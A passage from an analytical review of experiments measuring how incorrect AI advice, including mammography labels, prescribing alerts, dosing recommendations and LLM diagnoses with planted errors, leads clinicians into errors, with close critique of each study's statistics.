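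|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels increased missed cancers by 18 to 30 percentage points and unnecessary scans by 29 to 35 points. In relative terms, missed cancers rose as much as twelvefold, while unnecessary scans less than doubled because the radiologists already ordered them for half of these healthy patients. Reporting only the final rates (86% for unnecessary scans and 33% for missed cancers) would make false alarms look far more persuasive than labels that missed a cancer, and reporting only the ratios would suggest the opposite.

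The wrong labels led the radiologists to reverse at least 19% to 31% of the right decisions they would otherwise have made about the cancers, and at least 60% to 71% of those they would have made about the healthy patients. By this measure, false alarms had the stronger effect.

In the two mammography experiments built around missed cancers, by contrast, false marks did less harm than missing marks. The labels may explain part of the difference, because "abnormal" applies to the whole image, and radiologists can't check it without ruling out every possible abnormality. But they still sent 80.5% of the falsely labelled healthy patients for CT when a box showed them where to look.

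The stakes may matter more, since delaying treatment by ignoring a true warning of lung cancer could do more harm than the cost and radiation of an unnecessary CT scan. The researchers had also told the radiologists that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75 and that the set contained more disease than usual. Under those conditions, a radiologist might reasonably order a scan after an "abnormal" label even if she saw nothing suspicious.

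The four cancers were easy to see, since the radiologists missed almost none of them unaided. The increase in misses is therefore more striking than it would be for hard-to-see cancers. Difficulty alone cannot explain these errors, though it might explain those in Gaube's experiment.

These rates come from very few readings. The researchers excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story, which left five, so each false-negative rate is based on 20 readings and each false-positive rate on 40. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, which is why the unaided miss rate can be 2.7% when a single error in 20 would be 5%. The plausible range for the unaided false-positive rate is 19% to 82%. The exclusion was reasonable because the researchers wanted to study people who believed the AI was real, but it may have removed the radiologist least inclined to follow the AI.

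Bernstein and colleagues suggest that hospitals could reduce the harm from incorrect AI results by deleting the results from patients' files or by adding boxes around suspicious areas on the image. Deletion might help because a radiologist may be reluctant to contradict an AI result that a lawyer could later find on file. The evidence for both suggestions is thin. Deletion lowered the false-positive rate by 5.5 percentage points, or about two readings in 40, and its effect on missed cancers was not statistically significant.

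The rate of missed cancers was lower with boxes (20.7%) than without them (33.0%), although none of the four cancers had a box, because their labels were "normal". Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these four. However, the session with boxes always came last. By then, the radiologists had seen each X-ray three times and may have become more familiar with the images or more wary of the AI.

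The radiologists always read without AI first, so a general change over time could also explain some of the difference between unaided and aided readings, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A general shift toward ordering more scans would have reduced missed cancers, and a shift toward ordering fewer would have reduced unnecessary scans, yet both errors increased. The radiologists also became more accurate on X-rays with correct labels, which suggests they were following the labels.

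### Systematic errors and newer software

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested AI with a systematic bias, whereas the wrong labels in the experiments above followed no pattern that a doctor could learn. One version of the AI, for example, treated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

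The clinicians' judgements were 73.0% accurate without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas behind the AI's prediction, which could have revealed that the model relied on irrelevant areas. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased model, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

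The 11-point excess is much smaller than most of those in Bernstein's experiment, but the two measure different things. Jabbour's clinicians made three judgements about each patient, so advice that misled them about one disease could leave the other two judgements unaffected. They could also check the AI's prediction against the patient's history and other clinical information, while Bernstein's radiologists had only an image. Jabbour's experiment had a much larger sample and an unaided comparison, so its result is the more dependable estimate for doctors who have the patient's details.

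Software improvements since these experiments do not directly change the findings about wrong advice, because the researchers controlled when the advice was wrong. But experience with AI may have changed how doctors respond to such advice. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which only about a third of American radiologists reported using AI. Radiologists who have since used it every day may have learned where it fails, or may have stopped checking it. The ECG results are even older and come mostly from doctors in training.

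A more recent chest X-ray experiment, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), tested a certified AI tool already in clinical use. In it, 231 physicians each judged 20 X-rays before and after seeing the tool's output, which gave 4,620 pairs of answers. CT scans had established whether each patient had a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. According to the study's title, AI redirected CT use instead of reducing it. If so, counting the scans ordered would miss changes in which patients received them, much as counting diagnoses missed the effect on treatment in Southern and Arnsten's experiment. But the questions about ordering CT scans differed before and after the AI output, which could explain some of the apparent redirection.

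## Prescribing with false and missing safety alerts

An electronic prescribing system checks each drug order against stored rules and the patient's record, including allergies, illnesses and other drugs. If a doctor orders ibuprofen for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, the software can warn that the combination may cause bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, usually by giving a reason. A missing alert is harder to notice than a false one, because the screen looks the same as it does after a safe order. Alerts can be missing because no rule covers the problem or the software has malfunctioned.

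A prescribing alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so a false alert challenges a decision she has already made. Most orders trigger no alert, and she can easily take that as a sign that the order is safe.

### Students using a faulty alert system

Lyell and colleagues tested both false and missing alerts on 120 medical students who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors in Australia. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of them dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the possible harm as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three.

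Each alert described the problem with the student's order and linked to a standard drug reference, which students could also open at any time. They could then remove the drug or give a reason for overriding the alert. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, so they should always check the reference and trust it over the alert. In scenarios without alerts, students knew that no software was checking their orders.

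| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The second row gives the commission errors, in which students left out a drug that the patient needed. The paper's figures of "56.9% more" commission errors and "28.7% more" missed errors are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, students withheld safe drugs almost nine times as often with false alerts as without any alerts. The paper also says that incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors of all kinds by 86.6%, which is a relative increase, from 320 errors to 597. However, the two totals appear to come from different numbers of scenarios, because the researchers excluded those in which a planned interruption did not happen. The increase per scenario was closer to 70%.

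False alerts raised the error rate by about twice as many percentage points as missing alerts did, but much of that difference comes from how often students erred without help. They already missed almost half of the dangerous drugs, so missing alerts could add at most 51 points to the error rate, while false alerts could add up to 93. Missing alerts led students to get wrong at least 56% of the decisions they would otherwise have got right, and false alerts at least 61%, so the two did similar damage by that measure.

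The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two faults, because both occurred in the same scenarios. A student who removed a safe drug after a false alert may have thought she had found the problem on the list and stopped looking. Some of the 28.7-point rise in missed errors may therefore come from the false alert. Testing this would require scenarios with a missing alert and no false one.

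Withholding a drug was also easier in the study than in practice. The researchers told students to deal with any error by leaving the drug out, whereas a doctor who rejects one drug still has to treat the patient and will often look for another. Students appeared to substitute a different drug in 43 cases despite the instructions, but only six of these followed a false alert. The 64.3% figure therefore measures how often students accepted a false warning, and it probably overstates how often patients would go untreated.

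The students overrode some correct alerts, often because the patient was already taking the drug or had a condition it would treat. Longer drug lists and interruptions did not clearly change how often incorrect alerts misled them.

### How much the students checked

The prescribing system recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these records for each student's six scenarios without a planned interruption. Students opened at least one page in 64.7% of these scenarios. Eleven students never opened any, although the researchers had told everyone to check.

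When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it in scenarios without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct alerts. They were also less likely to open the page about the dangerous drug when its alert was missing than when the alerts were switched off. Each student worked under all of these conditions, in random order, so the alerts probably reduced checking. But students made the fewest errors when the alerts were correct, even though they read least then, because those alerts identified the problem.

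When alerts were incorrect, students who checked less made more errors. Those who withheld a safe drug after a false alert had spent 23.6% of their time reading, compared with 29.7% for those who did not make this error. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reduced checking very likely caused errors. That is plausible, but students chose what to look up, and those who opened the right page may have known more about the drug or already suspected a problem.

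Students often made the error even after opening the right page. Among those who opened the page that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the drug. When the alert for a dangerous drug was missing, 46% of students missed the danger despite opening the page that described it. The figure was 35% when students worked without any alerts, so some of these errors came from poor knowledge or hasty reading rather than from reliance on the software.

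In these scenarios, 77% of students missed the dangerous drug when its alert was missing. If the 46% is a share of the students who opened the page, no more than about 42% can have opened it, even if everyone who did not open it missed the drug. Students therefore seem to have checked less when they had alerts, and to have missed more of what they read.

### Treatment recommendations for practising doctors

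In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Each clinician made five choices alone and twelve with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations and made four of the twelve wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

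Five experts rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Each clinician's score was the rating of the drug they picked. Scores averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with a wrong one. The drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant, but the gain with correct ones was not.

The difference of 0.058 between these averages could mean that about 6 more choices in every 100 went from the best drug to a poor one, or that about 12 in 100 dropped by half a point. It does not mean that the error rate rose by 5.8 percentage points, because the averages are not shares of right answers.

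The effect may be small because the wrong advice was easy to avoid. The screen listed five drugs, and only the top one was wrong, so a clinician could pick a reasonable alternative from the same list. Jacobs and colleagues also presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, which gave clinicians no chance to build trust in any one model.

Careless answers may have weakened the result too. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Someone picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and an expert who ignored the software should match it more often, because most of the recommendations were good. The researchers recruited through social media and offered a $20 gift card, so some participants may have clicked through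 without reading the cases.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. The doctors prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When they saw an AI system's suggested dose, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patient without advice. Explaining the suggestion made no clear difference.

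This experiment does not give an error rate, because doctors do not agree on the best doses for sepsis and the researchers did not include deliberately wrong suggestions. A shift towards the AI's dose could have helped or harmed a patient. The result does show that AI suggestions can influence experienced doctors. Neither years of practice nor attitudes to AI were strongly linked to how closely they followed the suggested dose.

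The same group later tested doses that most specialists would consider dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor reviewed six patients, chose doses, saw an AI recommendation and could revise the doses. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. For example, one greatly increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the dose automatically.

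The doctors would have stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe recommendations and 29% of its safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior opinion without stopping the AI. The abstract also describes the 92% as a share of clinicians, when it is a share of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The doctors would have let about 17% of the unsafe recommendations go ahead, or 8% if a senior colleague caught every case referred to them.

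The 17% can't be compared with an unaided rate, because a doctor working alone has no recommendation to stop. Few doctors would have chosen such extreme doses themselves, so most of the 17% probably reflects the AI's advice. But 17% did not necessarily prescribe the unsafe dose, since a doctor could fail to stop the AI and still choose a different dose.

Counting accepted and rejected recommendations doesn't capture all of their influence, because doctors can reject an extreme dose and still adjust their own prescription in response to it. Doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe recommendations and by 0.01 after safe ones. Festor and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how far the unsafe doses were from normal practice.

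Nineteen of the doctors wore working eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Their attention to the AI's explanations did not clearly increase, although the sample was too small to rule out an increase. Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have recognised most of the unsafe doses from their own knowledge, which the students in Lyell's experiment often could not do.

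In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided in an online task whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 invented patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% in both groups. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered.

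The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of patients labelled highly sensitive but to only 55.7% of those labelled less sensitive. They withheld a useful treatment from the other 44.3% of the second group, much as Lyell's students withheld safe drugs after false alerts. All the physicians saw the labels, so it is unclear how many patients they would have left untreated without them. Some withholding was sensible, because the physicians knew the drug was unproven and had to leave some patients untreated to learn whether it worked.

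The labels also affected what the physicians learned. After 60 patients, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, whom they had expected to benefit less. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

### Pharmacists checking filled prescriptions

Before a medicine leaves a pharmacy, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the bottle match the prescription. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed American pharmacists made 200 such checks on a computer, 100 alone and 100 with AI advice, by comparing a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference image. The AI indicated whether features such as the pill's colour, shape and imprint matched, and for half of the pharmacists it also showed how certain it was.

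| AI mistake | Error without AI | Error, certainty hidden | Error, certainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the right pills | 5.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| Approved the wrong pills | 18.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |

When the AI rejected the right pills, pharmacists' errors rose by 8.4 percentage points if it displayed its certainty and 13.4 points if it did not. Lyell's false alerts also warned against a safe drug, but they raised errors by 56.9 points. One likely reason is that pharmacists could check the advice by comparing two pictures on the same screen, while the students had to open a reference and interpret what they read. The pharmacists also took longest over these cases, averaging 7.6 seconds with the AI's certainty shown and 9.3 seconds without it. The consequences also differ, because rejecting the right pills leads to another check and usually only delays the medicine.

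Lester and colleagues have very little evidence for their conclusion that displaying the AI's certainty protected pharmacists from approving the wrong pills. The AI approved the wrong pills in only two of the 100 checks, so each error rate comes from 30 decisions by 15 pharmacists. The rates of 23.3% and 16.7% differ by only two errors (seven versus five).

The unaided pharmacists also saw a different set of images, which further weakens the comparison. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with the same type of AI, in which 93% of the AI's incorrect predictions confused pills of the same colour and shape. People probably find such pills harder to tell apart too. If so, the unaided error rates in the table are too low for the images that the AI got wrong, and its mistakes did less harm than the table suggests.

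Kim and colleagues measured trust instead of errors. In one part of their experiment, the AI appeared only if it disagreed with a decision the pharmacist had just made, like a prescribing alert. When it wrongly challenged a correct decision, the pharmacists' trust fell by about 2 points more, on a 100-point scale, than when the same kind of mistake was visible from the start. False alerts may therefore make users more willing to ignore later ones. But these pharmacists learned after every case whether the AI had been right, whereas a doctor who cancels an order because of a false alert may never find out that it was false.

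### Students, practising prescribers and real alerts

Lyell and colleagues say their results indicate how alerts affect new doctors but may not apply to experienced prescribers. The students are reasonable stand-ins for junior doctors, who often enter the drug orders when a patient arrives in hospital. The researchers based the scenarios on that work. However, only 7 of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair.

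Experienced doctors should resist false alerts better than the students did, at least for drugs they prescribe often. The effect of missing alerts is harder to predict. An experienced doctor would recognise more dangerous orders on her own, so she has more right decisions to lose if she relies on the software. Suppose she would miss 20% of dangerous drugs unaided. If missing alerts turned 56% of her right decisions into errors, as they did for the students, her error rate would rise by 45 points to 65%. She would probably rely on alerts less than the students did, but missing alerts could still raise her error rate by at least as much as they raised theirs.

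Wrong advice had smaller effects in the experiments with qualified staff than the 29 and 57 percentage points found among students. It raised the error rate of Goddard's general practitioners by about 17 points, though this estimate depends on assumptions, and that of Lester's pharmacists by at most 13. But the experiments used different tasks and kinds of advice, so experience may not explain the gap. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to give the same faulty alerts to students and practising doctors.

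In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians followed the false labels much as members of the public had in the team's earlier study, so their medical experience seemed to give them little protection. The drug was invented, and they could not have learned about it in training. This suggests that experience helps mainly when prescribers know the particular drug, and that they may be as easily misled as students when they prescribe an unfamiliar one.

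A simulated alert may also influence prescribers more than a real one. Lyell's students saw at most one planned alert per scenario, and every correct alert concerned a serious risk. Hospital doctors see many alerts of little relevance and, as Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera note, frequently override them. A doctor who dismisses several alerts a day would probably dismiss a false one more readily than a student who had just watched a video of the system working correctly. The 64.3% is therefore probably too high for routine alerts, although half of the planned alerts in the experiment were false, which could have made students who checked them suspicious.

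Frequent overriding matters less for missing alerts, since there is nothing to dismiss. The simulation differs from practice in ways that could shift the result in either direction. Hospital doctors are responsible for real patients, which should make them more careful. But they also have less time than the students, nobody has just reminded them to check, and most of the lists they work through contain no dangerous drug. If they rarely look anything up, with or without alerts, they will miss more dangerous orders than the students did when working unaided. Missing alerts would then add fewer errors, even though more patients would receive a dangerous drug.

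## Trials of written AI advice containing deliberate errors

Advice from a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram, which a radiologist can check by looking at the spot. The advice is written in prose and gives a diagnosis, the findings that support it, and often the tests to order next. For example, it might give heart failure as the cause of a patient's breathlessness because her legs are swollen and a blood marker of heart strain is high. Both findings may be real, but a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lungs can also produce them. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to confirm the findings in the notes, recall what else could cause them, and look for evidence that the text leaves out, which is most of the work of diagnosing the patient without the advice.

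In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists cases with descriptions averaging 55 words, along with much longer advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. Its step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, and its lists of five possible diagnoses averaged 209. People defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Fluent prose may increase this deference, but none of the studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested that directly. Good reasons also don't guarantee a right answer. In the skin-lesion experiment by Xu and colleagues, a language model supplied reasons for whichever label it received.

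To measure how doctors respond to a particular mistake, researchers need to fix the text of the advice in advance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 158 hospital admission records to seven models, five times each, and compared the lists of diagnoses on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). GPT-4o's lists scored 0.15. Advice also changes as companies update their models. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, ChatGPT's advice on one patient stayed much the same until August 2023, but by May 2024 it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

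### Errors planted in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from GPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases.

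Reading the advice was optional, and physicians could also use conventional references. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Average over all six cases | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
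| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The often-quoted 18.3-point drop in top-choice accuracy comes from a statistical model; the raw difference between the two groups is 14.4 points. For the reasoning score, three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, so a participant could lose points without naming the wrong disease.

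These averages understate the effect of the errors, because both groups had correct advice for the other three cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap in top-choice accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points, or 37 after adjustment. If those cases were also about as difficult as the rest, physicians with access to wrong advice misdiagnosed roughly 38% to 46% of them. The gap on those cases would be smaller if physicians who noticed an error then rejected some of the correct advice too, because some of the lost accuracy would come from the other cases.

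Physicians who never opened the advice can't have followed it. If they made up 30% of each group, the raw gap on the flawed cases would be about 41 points among the physicians who opened the advice.

None of these figures measures excess error, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without advice. If unaided physicians would have diagnosed 62% of the three flawed cases correctly, the wrong advice did no harm and the 29-point gap is entirely the benefit of correct advice. If they would have diagnosed 85% correctly, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 23 points. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial aimed to measure the extent of automation bias, but that requires an unaided group.

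Other trials can't supply the missing figure, because the benefit of a language model varies so much between them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

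Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

### Adding a warning signal

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a way to reduce the harm. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone's advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers based the rating on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

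The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial's abstract gives only this average over all six cases, not either group's error rate on the three cases with flawed advice. If the signals made no difference when the advice was correct, they raised scores on those three cases by about 15 points. But favourable ratings could also have encouraged physicians to use correct advice, which would make that gain smaller.

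In the first trial, planted errors lowered the same kind of score by about 14 points over six cases. If the errors lowered scores by as much in this trial, the signals recovered roughly half of the loss. This estimate is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

Planted errors probably make such signals look more effective than they would be in practice. The researchers inserted mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so three other models assessing the same case had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models may also get the case wrong, and the light could then indicate that the wrong advice is reliable. The signals also gave physicians a second opinion from three models. Physicians could have improved their scores by simply following the light, so the higher scores don't show that they examined the advice more critically.

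Software can also hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states, using AI predictions instead of written advice. Clinicians made less accurate treatment decisions with the predictions than without them. When the software withheld some predictions, unnecessary treatment returned to the unaided level. But clinicians failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed treatment, significantly more than when they worked alone. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as reassurance, as some mammogram readers seem to do when software leaves a cancer unmarked.

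### Lower trust, but frequent acceptance

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant saw 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4, and accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

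Participants made 1,428 decisions. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 correct ones (83.5%). Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the rejections include 50 missed deadlines. Without those, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and 86.9% of the correct ones.

Participants also rated each recommendation for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average of these ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjustment for other differences. This average combines ratings from participants who accepted a recommendation with ratings from those who rejected it, so it could fall even if everyone who accepted wrong advice trusted it fully. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether individual participants recognised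 an error before accepting it.

Participants did not reject more of the software's errors as they gained experience with it, even though more than half of its advice was wrong. After every case, they learned whether the advice had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Participants accepted that first error 41% of the time (28 of 68) and the later ones 51% of the time (346 of 680). The later errors may have been more plausible, so these results do not prove that the feedback was useless.

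The 50% is a rate of agreement, because participants never gave their own diagnosis. Some would have reached the same wrong conclusion unaided. Others may have had no firm opinion, since nurses usually leave diagnosis to a physician. The researchers say the task was not meant to test independent diagnostic skill. They recruited through a paid online panel and did not verify anyone's profession, which is another reason not to apply the figure to practising doctors.

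### How often doctors gave up a right answer

Some recent studies recorded what doctors would have answered without the model, but they relied on the model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. The most informative is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, with passages from guidelines and a textbook cited in support. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

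The model's assistance raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also let readers separate the decisions by whether the advice was right.

| First answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 became wrong (35.4%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | None became right |
| Wrong | Correct | 171 | 110 became right (64.3%) |
| Right | Correct | 473 | 6 became wrong (1.3%) |

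The 17 harmful switches were 2.3% of all 736 decisions, 18.5% of the 92 with wrong advice, and 35.4% of the 48 in which the advice was wrong and the physician's first answer was right. When the advice was wrong, the physicians' error rate rose from 47.8% before they saw it to 66.3% after, an excess error of 18.5 percentage points. Both the 35.4% and the excess error are close to the estimates for Goddard's general practitioners. Because the 35.4% is based on only 48 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%.

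The physicians were better at telling good advice from bad than Goddard's general practitioners, who accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate. The physicians adopted 64.3% of the correct answers that contradicted their own wrong ones. At the rates in the table, the model would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 47% of its answers were wrong.

Physicians often misjudged the citations meant to help them check written advice. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the model's advice was wrong. In 23 of these, the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported the advice, and in 15 of those 23 they abandoned their right answer. When they saw no support in the citations, they abandoned it in only 2 of 25 decisions. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues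 conclude that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

The citations may not have caused the switches. Physicians rated each passage after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously. Testing whether citations had an effect would require showing the same wrong answer with and without them. Physicians in the study also had to assess every passage before continuing, whereas in a busy clinic they might glance at the list of sources and be reassured that it was there.

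### Whether written reasoning exposes mistakes

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive one of three forms of GPT-4 advice or no advice. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. The researchers kept GPT-4's mistakes as they were.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with unaided group | Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
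|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them spot many mistakes, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it does help physicians do so. The larger overall gain with step-by-step reasoning is probably due in part to GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned that way.

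Agreement was notably high, at 63% to 80%, when the first entry in the list of five diagnoses was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so readers stop considering anything else. This can't fully explain the agreement, because the correct diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong. The forms of advice also contained different mistakes. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases when it gave little or no explanation, seven when it gave the list and four when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and the extra errors in the list may have been more believable.

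These rates also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. If one in five would have done so, for example, most of the agreement in the first and third rows of the table would have occurred without GPT-4, but less than a third of the 63% to 80% agreement for the list would have.

Yu and colleagues tested the effects of an AI's diagnoses and its reasoning separately by showing physicians first one, then the other. Each of 28 physicians diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with ten suggestions from OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's reasoning as well. The suggestions significantly improved the physicians' scores, but adding the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. Physicians were much less likely to improve when the correct disease was missing from the list, and seeing the reasoning did not help.

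That last result is weak evidence of how often wrong advice misled physicians. The researchers grouped answers that got worse with answers that stayed the same, so a physician who was right at first and ignored a wrong list counted as not improving. A list without the correct disease also does little to help a physician find it. Physicians could therefore have failed to improve even if none of them adopted a wrong suggestion.

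*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Physicians made 1,680 diagnoses before and after seeing a model's output. They corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and kept all 808 right ones. This is surprising, because clinicians in the ear study and in Chanda's experiment dropped a few right answers even when the software agreed with them. The result can't show that physicians resisted wrong advice unless the model contradicted some of the 808 right diagnoses, and the counts of right and wrong answers alone don't show how often it did.

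Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for one patient before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, or 14%. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students whose answers got worse evidently knew that the chatbot had influenced them but didn't realize it had led them away from the right diagnosis.

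## What records and trials from routine care show

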